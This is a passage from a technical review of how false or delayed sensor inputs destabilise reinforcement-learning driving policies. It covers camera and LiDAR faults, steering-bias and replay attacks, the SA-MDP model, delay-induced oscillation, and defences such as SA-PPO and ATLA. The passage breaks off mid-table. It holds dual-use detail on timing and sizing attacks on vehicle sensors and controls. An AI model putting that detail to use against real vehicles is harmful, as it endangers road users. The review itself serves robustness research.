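### Policies with both a camera and a LiDAR

None of the policies above used LiDAR, and there is very little evidence on RL drivers that combine it with a camera. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, found that most RL systems still use few sensors and little sensor fusion. Many leave out LiDAR, and many rely on waypoints supplied by the simulator, so the policy has to infer much less about the road from sensor data.

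The closest test is in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), which used the RL algorithm DreamerV3. DreamerV3 first learns a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's observations will change. It then trains the policy on those predictions. In the CARLA driving simulator, the agent received a camera image, a LiDAR point cloud and several bird's-eye views of the road. It had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road while up to five of its inputs failed. The faults included random noise, glare, flickering brightness and lag, in which an input repeats old frames for several steps.

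The ordinary agent's score fell steeply as more inputs failed, often to around zero or below. An agent trained with added noise scored better under moderate noise but still got noticeably worse as the failures grew. The team's version, which ignores inputs that don't fit the world model's predictions, usually kept a high score. Lag hurt this version most consistently, and its score fell almost steadily as the lag got worse, perhaps because an old frame looks as normal as a current one.

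In separate tests with a single input, corrupting a larger share of the frames did more harm than making the corruption stronger. This fits the random attacks in *Less is More*, which needed about 25 steps to cause crashes in roughly half of the episodes for most of the attacked agents. The number of corrupted frames matters most when the attack isn't timed to particular moments.

These results are weak evidence about conflicts between camera and LiDAR. At least one input always stayed clean, and several of the inputs were bird's-eye views that the simulator draws from its own knowledge of the scene. A real car has no such view, and one clean bird's-eye view may be enough to drive by. The faults were also random rather than chosen by an attacker, and the team reported rewards instead of collision rates.

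Driving policies tested with fused camera and LiDAR input tend to be trained without reinforcement learning (RL). *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes one that learned from about 300,000 recorded frames of CARLA's autopilot. It was tested on 36 CARLA routes, averaging 1.5 kilometres, with its camera, its LiDAR or both corrupted. No published test appears to give a collision rate for an RL policy when an attacker makes its camera and LiDAR conflict.

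Outside driving, Jalalipour, Justo and Rekabdar (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Vulnerabilities and Emergent Patterns in Multimodal RL*, attacked a SAC policy that walks a simulated four-legged robot through a simple maze. The policy takes two modalities, joint angles and velocities, which they attacked separately and together. They used a white-box form of FGSM that shifts the inputs to lower the reward predicted by SAC's critic. Attacking both modalities could leave the robot wandering near the start. Attacking only the angles did more damage than attacking only the velocities.

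Jalalipour and colleagues conclude that the damage grows with a modality's share of the input, and they put velocity's share at about a quarter. But 14 of the 27 inputs they list for the robot are velocities. If the attack covered all 14, share can't explain the result, and the policy may depend more on the angles. They acknowledge that a policy biased towards one modality could behave differently. Counting inputs is therefore a poor way to guess which of a driving policy's sensors an attacker would choose. A small error in a single speed reading may change the braking more than an error in an image containing thousands of numbers.

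### Camera blackouts and LiDAR noise in a maze

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) compared how several RL algorithms cope when a sensor stops giving useful data. A small robot had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre maze without hitting anything. Some policies used only a camera and others only a LiDAR with 20 distance readings, plus the distance and direction to the goal. The maze contained a square zone in which the camera image went black or the LiDAR readings picked up random noise of up to five metres. A 3-by-3-metre zone covers 9% of the maze and a 7-by-7-metre zone covers 49%.

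The LiDAR policies trained without noise reached the goal in 87.2% of episodes with TD3 and 83.0% with PPO. With the largest noise zone, those figures fell to 51.4% and 35.2%. Training with a small noise zone raised PPO's result in the largest zone to 54.0% but lowered its result in a clean maze to 68.0%. The same training lowered TD3's results in every test.

The camera tests added two policies with memory, DreamerV3 and PPO-LSTM, which is PPO with a network that carries information from step to step. Among the policies trained without blackouts, DreamerV3 fell from 90.8% to 73.2% when the maze contained a 3-by-3-metre blackout zone, and TD3 fell from 88.8% to 68.4%. All four policies performed much worse with larger zones. The table shows how training with a small blackout zone changed the results.

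| Camera policy | Trained and tested without blackouts | Trained with blackouts, tested without | Trained and tested with blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
| TD3 | 88.8% | 82.4% | 73.2% |
| PPO-LSTM | 82.2% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| PPO | 71.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |

The training algorithm is a poor guide to how a policy will behave under attack. Memory didn't consistently help robots cross a blackout, even though it lets them remember where the goal was. DreamerV3 came out best, but PPO-LSTM came out worst after blackout training, behind PPO without memory, which Wisniewski and colleagues found surprising. The rankings also differed in other tests. TD3 beat PPO in the maze, but in the left-turn experiment it crashed most often under random lures.

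Training with noise also changed the policy's behaviour in a way the success rates don't show. In one set of 100 runs with the largest LiDAR noise zone, the PPO policy trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times, often because the robot barely moved inside the noise. The policy trained with noise reached the goal more often, 49 times, because it kept driving when its readings were useless, but it crashed in the other 51 runs.

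The reward explains why the policy drove blind instead of stopping. The policy lost 1 point for a crash, gained 1 point for reaching the goal, and lost 1/50 of a point for each step, so waiting until the 50-step limit also lost it 1 point. If we ignore the step penalties during the drive, driving blind with a 49% chance of success earns about 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02 on average, while standing still earns −1. Driving was therefore the right choice under this reward, although a car whose LiDAR has failed should slow down or stop.

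A simpler test with no obstacles showed the same behavior. A camera policy trained without blackouts reached the goal in all 100 runs when the camera worked, but in only 5 of 100 when a 3-by-3-metre blackout surrounded the goal, because the robot stopped inside the blackout. After training with blackouts, the policy succeeded 75 times by driving in circles until it touched the goal, a tactic that would be dangerous in traffic.

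This benchmark shows that a higher success rate under sensor failure can come with more crashes. However, it tests a slow robot rather than a car, and the faults are obvious ones that no attacker is trying to hide. No policy receives both sensors, so the benchmark can't show what happens when they disagree.

### A driver that withstood false readings

One experiment suggests the opposite. In their 2024 conference poster *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, He and Mori attacked a Q-learning driver in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Q-learning is an older RL method that learns a score for each available action and picks the highest-scoring one. When the car was turning and already off-centre on the same side, the attack added an error of 0.1 or 0.3 to its position and angle readings, in the direction most likely to cause a crash. The success rate was close to zero.

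He and Mori then changed the driving policy's actions instead of its readings. Under the same conditions, they replaced each steering choice with the neighbouring one. This worked in about 60% of 50 runs, and in 78% when they loosened the trigger so that the attack acted more often.

They attribute the difference to the driver's coarse steering, which has only five settings (0.5, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.5). Suppose the true readings would lead to steering of 0.02 and the false ones to 0.04. A policy with continuous steering would turn the wheel twice as far on the false readings. A driver that picks the nearest of the five settings would choose 0 both times, which removes the error. But if the false readings led to 0.06, the driver would choose 0.1, so coarse steering blocks small errors and exaggerates some larger ones.

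This explanation is plausible, but two other features of the experiment also favoured the driver. First, the sensor attack was crude. In a longer version of the poster, *Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, He, Zhao and Mori say they did not necessarily optimise it for RL, although the errors were fairly large. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, calculated each false observation to produce a particular action. Second, the attack on actions was much stronger than it sounds, because moving from 0.1 to the next setting, 0.5, makes the car steer five times as hard.

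The left-turn tests used policies with continuous control. Calculated false observations caused crashes in 96% of tests against PPO, compared with 100% when the attack controlled the action directly. Against TD3 and FNI-RL, both kinds of attack had a 94% crash rate. The policies did almost nothing to limit the effect of false inputs on their actions. The two studies suggest that the Q-learning driver survived because its steering was coarse and the attack was weak. They don't show that RL drivers in general can ignore false sensor data.

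### Attacks on the steering itself

An attacker who can alter a car's steering commands bypasses its sensors and any checks on them, but needs access to the controls. In *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) used such attacks to compare three kinds of driver on a CARLA motorway. Each had to overtake six slower cars. The attacker tried to cause a side collision, acting mainly while the car was alongside another vehicle.

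The attacker could add a bias to each steering adjustment, up to a limit. The car blends 10% of the new adjustment with 90% of the previous steering command, so even the largest bias allowed changes the steering by only a tenth of its maximum in one step. If the attacker holds the bias for k steps and the driver doesn't correct it, the accumulated change is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

of maximum steering. After ten steps, or one second, that comes to 65%. Smoothing therefore protects well against a single false command and poorly against a sustained one.

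With the largest bias, the attack cut the driving reward of a camera-based SAC policy by 84%, from 346 to 55. This attacker observed the road through its own camera. Another version used only a motion sensor, which is easier to hide in a car, and learned to attack by imitating the camera version. It was somewhat less reliable but still caused side collisions. The effect of both attacks changed sharply between a quarter and three quarters of the largest bias, which suggests that the policy could correct errors up to a threshold.

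The three drivers failed in different ways. CARLA's autopilot, a modular system with a conventional steering controller, handled small disturbances well and large ones badly. The camera-based SAC policy was less precise in normal driving but withstood large disturbances better. The other SAC policy took eight numbers from the modular system instead of images, including the car's speed and its deviation from the planned path. It stayed stable until the bias passed a threshold, then got worse quickly. Whether an RL policy is the more resilient driver can thus depend on the size of the disturbance, even on the same road and with the same attacker.

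## Why do inconsistent inputs make a policy's behaviour unstable?

A car's behaviour is unstable if each correction it makes creates an error that needs another correction. A false reading that makes the car brake once for no reason does not make it unstable if it then drives on normally. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car 30 centimetres to the left of its lane centre. A stable driver steers back and the offset shrinks, but an unstable one overshoots to 40 centimetres on the right, then 55 on the left, even though none of its steering commands looks absurd on its own.

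### Measuring instability

RL researchers call part of this problem *action oscillation*, which *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) defines as choosing different actions in consecutive steps although the state has barely changed. Researchers often overlook it because they usually judge a policy by its total reward. Three kinds of unstable driving are easy to measure from a log of the car's commands and position.

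| Behaviour | What to measure | Sign of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating steering | Steering reversals per second, and the average change between consecutive commands | Both are well above their values on the same road with true inputs |
| Alternating between braking and accelerating | Switches between brake and throttle per minute | Frequent switches that traffic doesn't explain |
| Growing lateral error | Each peak distance from the lane centre, divided by the previous peak | The ratio stays above 1 |

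Another option is to split the steering signal into slow and fast components. *Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing* (2022) uses the score

S = (2 / (n × fₛ)) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + Mₙfₙ)

where Mᵢ is the size of the component with frequency fᵢ, and fₛ is the number of commands per second. A swing repeated five times a second scores ten times as much as an equally large swing repeated every two seconds.

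Policies can oscillate without any attacker. In the overtaking task of *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026), some otherwise competent agents almost never succeeded in the heaviest traffic, because small, persistent steering jitter made them wobble out of their lane. Testing an attack therefore requires running the same policy without the attack for comparison.

Collision rates can't replace these measures, because a car can drive into a truck with its throttle steady or weave along an empty road without hitting anything. The STA attack raised a PPO policy's collision rate about fivefold, but Xiong and Chang report only collisions and numbers of attacks, so their results don't show whether the cars swerved.

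### A model of false observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which adds an adversary, ν, to an ordinary RL problem. When the true state is s, the policy receives a false state ν(s) and chooses its action from that, but the next state depends on s and the chosen action.

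The adversary must pick the false state from a permitted set B(s). For a position sensor, B(s) might contain every position within two metres of the true one. For a fixed policy π, the value of each state under the strongest attack, Ṽ(s), satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

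The policy chooses action a from the false state ŝ, while the probability p of reaching the next state s′ depends on the true state s. R is the reward and γ the discount factor. The minimum corresponds to the false state with the worst long-run result, which may not do the most immediate damage. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess gives the correct values, so a computer can find the strongest attack exactly for a small problem.

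The analysis assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state, but a replay attacker also needs past observations. The model can cover this attacker if the state includes the last ten observations. STA's permitted set then has three members: the true observation, the one with an old image and the one with old numbers. The two altered observations can be much further from the truth than those in a typical B(s), which usually contain only small sensor errors.

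### When the best policy earns nothing

Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example with three states in a loop, S1 to S2 to S3 and back to S1. In each state the agent can stay or move on. It earns one point for moving out of S1 and one point for each step it stays in S2 or S3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, earning a point at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

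Without an adversary, the best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3, which earns 100 from any starting point. Under attack, the same policy earns nothing. The adversary shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays, and shows S1 when it is in S2 or S3, so it moves. The table gives the value of four policies under the strongest attack. (The paper's printed transition rules contain slips, but the rules above reproduce its values.)

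| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin-tossing policy ignores what it observes, so the attack does not reduce its reward, but even without an attack it earns only half of the possible reward. The ordinary optimal policy fails completely under the attack, though it does not oscillate. Once in S1, it stays there for ever.

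The example also shows why there may be no best memoryless policy, meaning one that acts only on the current observation. A best policy would have to do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. To match "always stay", it must earn 100 from S2 and S3, so it must always stay there. To match the coin toss from S1, it must sometimes move when it observes S1. But then the adversary can show it S1 while it is in S2 or S3, and it will sometimes move away and lose points.

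Memory can remove the dilemma if the agent has some information that the adversary can't falsify. For example, an agent that also sees its own rewards can stay for one step and check whether it earned a point. If it didn't, it was in S1, so it moves once and stays from then on. This earns 99 points from S1 and 100 from S2 or S3, whatever the adversary shows. In a car, a trustworthy wheel-speed sensor might serve a similar purpose.

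Inconsistent inputs can make a policy unstable even when it doesn't use a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) separate two kinds of weakness: a network that extracts the wrong features from its input, and a policy that is fragile even with perfect features. They demonstrate the second with an agent that crosses a small grid by looking up its actions in a table, so a better image network would not have helped. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by only one square repeatedly made it walk into a trap.

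### How much reward can an attack take?

The 2020 paper also proves a limit on the damage. It uses the total variation distance D between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here it measures how far a false observation can move the policy's choice of actions:

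largest loss of value ≤ α × largest D, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest reward

If false observations hardly change the probabilities of the policy's actions, they can't reduce its reward by much. Several robust training methods are based on this reasoning. For the coin toss, D is zero, so the bound correctly gives no loss.

For most other policies, the bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee. In the three-state example, α is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005. A PPO policy usually samples its steering from a normal distribution. To keep D that small, a false observation could shift the distribution's mean by only about 1.3% of its standard deviation.

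The bound also concerns lost reward, and a policy can lose reward by oscillating, driving steadily in the wrong direction or stopping. To explain oscillation in particular, we need to look at how errors arise and how the car's movement feeds them back.

### Combinations that training never contained

Training on matched inputs doesn't teach a policy how to handle mismatched ones. Suppose that in the training data, the car always slows for a stopped truck so that its speed v, in metres per second, is a quarter of its distance d from the truck, in metres. The correct deceleration is then v/4, but d/16 and v²/d give the same values, so all three rules fit the data equally well.

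All three rules had identical training scores, and at 20 metres and 5 metres per second they all brake at 1.25 metres per second squared. If an attacker replaces the image with one from a second earlier, when the truck was 25.7 metres away, but leaves the speed reading current, d/16 brakes harder, at 1.61, v²/d brakes more gently, at 0.97, and v/4 stays at 1.25. If the attacker keeps swapping the old image in and out, the cars using d/16 and v²/d alternate between two levels of braking, while the car using v/4 brakes steadily.

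Xiong and Chang prove that delaying one modality moves the policy's inputs at least as far from their normal distribution, in total variation distance, as it moves that modality alone. The proof works for a given pair of past and present states, but it has little to do with mismatch, because delaying both modalities together would give a bound at least as large, even though the two would agree with each other. Total variation is also a coarse measure for images. If each state produces exactly one image, two images that differ in a single pixel are as far apart as images of two different streets.

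The STA experiments don't isolate the effect of a mismatch. It is reasonable to infer that untested combinations make driving policies act erratically, but no one has yet measured this directly.

### Sensitivity to one input

How strongly a policy reacts to a false input depends on its sensitivity. Xiong and Chang assume that the policy is Lipschitz, which means there is a number L such that

change in action ≤ L × change in observation

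If a policy's brake command changes by at most 0.1 for each metre per second, a speed reading that is 3 metres per second too low can change the command by at most 0.3. One such reading causes a single wrong action, but if the attacker switches the error on and off at every step, the command can jump by 0.3 ten times a second, which is oscillation by any of the measures above.

Neural networks normally satisfy the Lipschitz assumption over a limited range of inputs, but L can be very large. The inequality gives only an upper bound on how much the policy's output can change, so a large L means that some change in the input could cause a large change in the output, but doesn't show that an old camera image does. The value of L also depends on the choice of units, since the observation combines pixel brightness with metres per second.

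The paper then compares the modalities as targets using the Jacobian J, a table of how much each output changes per unit change in each input feature. For a small change Δz in the features of modality m, the action changes by roughly JₘΔz. The paper therefore concludes that, if two modalities change by similar amounts, attacking the one with the larger Jacobian has more effect.

That conclusion doesn't follow in general, because the size of a Jacobian measures how much the action changes when the features change in the most sensitive direction. If one modality has the Jacobian [10, 0] and its features change by (0, 1), the action doesn't change. If another has the smaller Jacobian [1, 0] and its features change by (1, 0), the action changes by 1. The approximation also holds only for small changes, and a second-old image of a moving scene may differ too much from the current one.

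Xiong and Chang suggest that a policy is often more sensitive to speed and other numerical inputs than to images because the numerical inputs affect control more directly. They report no Jacobian values to support this, and their attack on the vision-language policy worked by delaying only the images. Fusion detectors often depend heavily on one modality, but we can't infer from a detector's dependence on LiDAR which input most affects a driving policy's steering.

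The evidence linking sensitivity to oscillation is better when inputs are genuine. Many methods for smoothing RL policies work by limiting the Lipschitz constant, according to the overview in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026). One of them cut the frequency score of the miniature race car's steering from 93.47 to 20.39. Less sensitivity isn't always safer, though. A policy with no sensitivity to its inputs, such as a coin toss, is unaffected by false readings but also can't respond to a real truck.

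### A wrong belief that outlasts the attack

A policy with memory, or a modular system with a tracker, combines new observations with its earlier estimates. Suppose its estimate of the distance to a truck is 90% the previous estimate and 10% the latest reading. If ten readings in a row are 15 metres too long, the estimate ends up 9.8 metres too long. After the attack stops and ten accurate readings come in, the estimate is still 3.4 metres too long.

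A gate can make this worse. The tracker described earlier discards measurements more than about 1.3 metres from its prediction. If an attacker has gradually shifted that prediction by 9.8 metres, the tracker could reject the true readings as outliers. The car would then keep acting on the wrong estimate even though its sensors were working correctly.

In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar chain of errors in how a car estimates its own position. Spoofed LiDAR points distort the car's motion estimate, the error carries over into localisation, and the car drifts. They consider this plausible if the attack lasts long enough and the fusion relies mainly on LiDAR. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds that replayed measurements can lead both the estimator and the controller to wrong states, causing the car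 to drift and possibly lose lateral stability. It also finds that an attacker who doesn't know the system can't easily force the car onto a chosen path.

Memory can also help. In 2021 experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues on simulated walking robots and similar tasks, policies with a memory network were more robust to learned attacks than policies without one. In maze tests by Wisniewski and colleagues, memory helped one algorithm but not another. Memory can't explain the crashes of STA's PPO and SAC victims, because they acted on one camera image and one set of numbers at a time. No driving experiment covered here has measured how long a false belief persists in an RL policy's memory after an attack ends.

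### Corrections that arrive too late

Feedback delay is the best understood cause of oscillation, and a simple equation captures it. Let x be the car's distance from the lane centre. The driver moves the car back at a rate proportional to the distance it observes, but the observation is T seconds old:

dx/dt = −K × x(t − T)

K is how strongly the driver corrects the error. With no delay and K = 2 per second, the error shrinks by 63% every half-second. With a delay, the driver keeps steering left after the car has reached the centre, because the old observation still shows the car on the right.

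*Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives the exact limit: the error dies out only if K × T is below π/2, or about 1.57. At the limit, the error can swing by a constant amount, as a sine wave does. A sine wave's rate of change runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the wave. The delay and the minus sign in the equation can produce this lead only if T is a quarter of a cycle, and the two sides of the equation have the same size only if K is 2π divided by the length of the cycle. Multiplying these values gives K × T = π/2.

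For K = 2, the longest tolerable delay is therefore about 0.79 seconds, and at that limit the car weaves with a period of 3.1 seconds. The car starts to overshoot at a much shorter delay, once K × T exceeds about 0.37, which here means 0.18 seconds. Correcting twice as hard halves the tolerable delay. K is in effect the policy's sensitivity to its lane position, so a highly sensitive policy reacts more strongly to a single old reading and also becomes unstable at shorter delays.

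A car has to turn before it drifts across the lane, so a slightly better model has the driver react to both the car's offset and its sideways speed. We set the sideways acceleration to −4 × offset − 4 × sideways speed, in metres and seconds. When neither input is delayed, this removes errors about as quickly as before. We can then delay the two inputs separately, as STA does, and calculate the longest delay at which errors still die out.

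| Delayed input | Longest delay with stable steering |
|---|---|
| Offset only | 1.37 s |
| Sideways speed only | 0.33 s |
| Both | 0.32 s |

In this model, the instability depends on whether the delay affects the input that damps the swings, not on whether the inputs conflict. Delaying both inputs together keeps them consistent with each other but is slightly worse than delaying either one alone. Other gains would give different numbers, but the result fits the STA study, where random delays also did more harm when they affected both parts of the observation.

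### What switching between fresh and stale data adds

An attacker with a limited budget can't delay every reading, so the car receives a mixture of old and current data. The trace below uses the simple driver with K = 2, which corrects four times a second, each time moving the car back by half the offset it observes. The car starts one metre from the lane centre and has been there for a while. Stale readings are half a second old, and in the last column every other reading is stale, starting with the first.

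| Time | All readings fresh | All readings stale | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.25 s | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 0.00 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.13 m | −0.50 m | −0.25 m |
| 1 s | 0.06 m | −0.75 m | −0.13 m |
| 1.25 s | 0.03 m | −0.75 m | −0.25 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.02 m | −0.50 m | −0.13 m |
| 1.75 s | 0.01 m | −0.13 m | −0.06 m |
| 2 s | 0.00 m | 0.25 m | −0.03 m |

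When every reading is stale, the car swings 75 centimetres past the centre and then slowly back, reversing direction once in two seconds. Alternating readings make the swings smaller but more frequent, with the car going at most 25 centimetres past the centre but reversing three times in the same period.

The difference is greater with older data. If all readings are 0.75 seconds old, the same car swings to 1.25 metres on one side and then 1.5 metres on the other, so its error grows. This happens below the equation's limit of 0.79 seconds because correcting only four times a second adds some delay. Alternating the old readings with fresh ones keeps every later swing below 40 centimetres, and the error dies out.

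Badly timed switching can also destabilise the car. According to the review *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* (2026), when the delay varies, the limit on K × T that guarantees stability falls from π/2 to 3/2, with T now the longest delay. *Stability and oscillation of linear delay differential equations* (2020) extends the 3/2 limit to delays that jump abruptly, as they do when an attacker switches between fresh and stale data. For K = 2, the limit on T drops only from 0.79 to 0.75 seconds. In models with more variables, the effect can be worse, since switching between two controllers that are each stable can sometimes make the car unstable.

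*Stochastic switching of delayed feedback suppresses oscillations in genetic regulatory systems* (2023) reports the same protective effect in models of gene regulation. Fast random switching between two delays suppressed oscillations, while slow switching left enough time at each delay for them to develop. If the same holds for a car, an unbroken run of stale readings would be more dangerous than the same number scattered through a drive. This may be one reason why STA's random delays did so little damage, although those policies control speed as well as steering and nobody has tested this explanation.

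### Swerving in driving experiments

Of these mechanisms, delay is the only one whose effect on steering researchers have measured directly, though not with drivers trained by RL. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, ran 180 lane-keeping tests in CARLA at 30 km/h. A conventional program steered using images from one camera, and those images reached the program late over a network. In some tests the steering commands also reached the car late.

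| Median camera delay | Median command delay | Routes completed | Lane-line crossings (average) | Lateral error, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | about 9 ms | 100% | 0.4 | 2.3 m |
| 136 ms | about 9 ms | 93% | 4.0 | 2.7 m |
| 211 ms | about 9 ms | 50% | 15.1 | 3.9 m |
| 287 ms | about 9 ms | 37% | 22.1 | 9.3 m |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 30% | 18.8 | 4.6 m |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 10% | 16.8 | 13.2 m |

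The steering began to oscillate and overshoot in bends, and the completion rate fell most sharply between delays of 136 and 211 milliseconds. We would expect a threshold like this from the delay equation. However, the controller had little margin to begin with, since its lateral error was 2.3 metres with no added delay.

The error column can mislead as a measure of instability because Khalil and Kwon calculated the error only from completed runs, leaving out the cars that swerved off the road. The fifth row has a smaller error than the fourth, although fewer cars finished. An attack study that measured steering only in episodes without a crash would have the same problem.

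*PLM-Net* (Khalil and Kwon, 2024) tested a neural network that had learned to steer by imitating a human driver and drove a simulated car at about 60 km/h. When its images were delayed, the network missed the start of a bend, and this error led to further wrong observations and a zigzag path that continued on the straight. The table compares its driving with and without delay. Steering runs from −1 to 1, and a difference of 0.19 is about 86 degrees of steering-wheel rotation. The last two columns are scores for the car's path, where lower is better.

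| Image delay | Average steering difference from the undelayed run | Deviation from lane centre | Instability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.19 | 0.034 |
| 0.15 s | 0.171 | 1.93 | 0.266 |
| 0.20 s | 0.192 | 4.03 | 0.072 |
| 0.25 s | 0.335 | 8.08 | 0.360 |
| 0.30 s | 0.226 | 16.10 | 0.391 |
| Varying, 0–0.35 s | 0.334 | 5.91 | 0.238 |

The car's path got steadily worse as the constant delay increased, and the car left the track at slightly longer delays. The other two columns are less regular. The simulation gives the same result every time, so each row comes from one run, and a small difference in where a swerve begins can change the score considerably. The 0.30-second steering figure is especially uncertain because, in the same table of the paper, the errors of a corrected version of the network almost exactly match those from the varying-delay test, which suggests a possible copying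 mistake.

The varying delay gives a rough check on the switching example. If it was spread evenly over its range, it averaged 0.175 seconds, but the car strayed further from the lane centre than with a constant 0.20 seconds. Occasional long delays evidently increased the error more than short ones reduced it. The delay in this test changed over time instead of alternating at every step, so the result doesn't contradict the trace.

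The effect of a delayed image depends heavily on the vehicle's speed. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a neural policy that stayed on its route with images up to 300 milliseconds old. But the simulated vehicle moved at 0.15 metres per second, so it travelled less than 5 centimetres in that time. A car at 54 km/h would travel 4.5 metres.

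Larger driving networks also perform worse when their commands are delayed. *SWIFT* (2026) delayed the commands of an end-to-end driver in CARLA and kept the previous commands active in the meantime. The driver's score fell from 75.6 at a delay of 100 milliseconds to 50.2 at 500 and 11.3 at 1,000. At the longest delay the network also made only one decision per second, so the test combines the effects of old information and infrequent corrections. The score also doesn't separate weaving from late braking or missed turns.

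None of these drivers shows what happens in an RL policy whose camera and LiDAR conflict. A neural policy has no single K to insert into the formula, because its sensitivity changes from scene to scene. Rahul Bulusu lists learned controllers without stability guarantees among the main gaps in the field in his survey *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Repeating the STA tests while logging steering, throttle and lane position would partly show whether conflicting inputs make such a policy unstable. The attack has made the cars unstable if they weave before they crash and keep weaving after the last false reading. If they only brake a second too late, the attack has caused a wrong action at a bad moment, and smoother steering would not have prevented the crash.

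## Can training or design make a driving policy withstand false inputs?

The most direct defence is to include attacks in the policy's training. This has helped image classifiers, because the correct label for a picture of a truck stays the same when the picture is slightly altered. An RL policy learns from the results of its own actions instead of from correct answers. If false readings make it crash in the first second of every drive, it never gets the experience it needs to learn to drive well.

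### Adding attacks to ordinary training

Plain adversarial training runs the policy in a simulator, replaces some or all of its observations with false ones close to the originals, and updates the policy with the usual RL algorithm. In the 2020 paper that introduced SA-MDPs, Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO on simulated walking robots. A one-legged robot trained without attacks earned an average reward of 3,168 in normal conditions and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. When attacks affected half of its training steps, it earned 174 in normal conditions and 42 under attack. Adversarial training also reduced a two-legged robot's reward in normal conditions from 4,620 to −11.

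Adversarial training can also fail less visibly, by protecting only against a weak attack. In Pong, a video game with scores from −21 to 21, an agent trained with attacks on half its frames still averaged 10.1 in normal play. Under a stronger attack, it scored −21, as did an agent without adversarial training.

One possible remedy is curriculum learning, in which training starts with little noise and gradually adds more. Lin, Nie and Hou (2025) use it in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* to train groups of automated cars that share the road with human drivers.

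### Penalising changes in the action

SA-PPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed instead, adds a penalty to PPO's training objective. It rests on the SA-MDP bound, by which false observations that barely change the policy's actions can't cost it much reward. For each state s that the policy visits, training searches the permitted set B(s) for the false observation that changes the average action most. For a single action such as steering, it then calculates

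penalty = ½ × (change in average action / standard deviation of the action)²

and adds this to the quantity that training minimises, multiplied by a weight κ.

Suppose the policy's steering averages 0.10 with the true reading and 0.16 with the worst false one, and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The averages are 0.6 standard deviations apart, so the penalty is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. If training lowers the average with the false reading to 0.12, the penalty drops to 0.02.

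The search takes the most computation. It can't start at the true reading and follow the slope, because the change in action and its slope are both zero there. One solution adds random noise to each search step. Another, convex relaxation, calculates an upper limit on how far the action can move for any reading in B(s). This takes a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network once, and the limit also serves as a certificate for that state.

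SA-PPO worked far better than plain adversarial training. A simulated humanoid's reward rose from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack and from 5,271 to 6,624 in normal conditions. The one-legged robot gained less, and its best version earned 1,403 under attack, 60% below its normal reward.

Increasing κ doesn't close that gap. When Zhang and colleagues raised it to 1.0 in their 2021 paper, the one-legged robot's normal reward fell to 1,436, less than half of what it earned with a smaller penalty.

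### Training against a learned attacker

The 2021 paper's own method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), replaces the simple attack with a second RL agent. The attacker first learns which false observations reduce the total reward of a fixed policy. Then the attacker is held fixed while the policy learns to earn reward despite it. These two steps repeat until training ends. The attacker can learn to plan ahead, for example by causing an error that is harmless at first but puts the robot in a worse position later.

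The table gives the rewards of two simulated robots, a four-legged walker (Ant) and a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), in normal conditions and under the most damaging of six kinds of attack. A negative reward generally means the robot went the wrong way. Each row describes the agent with median robustness among the 21 trained.

| Training | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacked | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, attacked |
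|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
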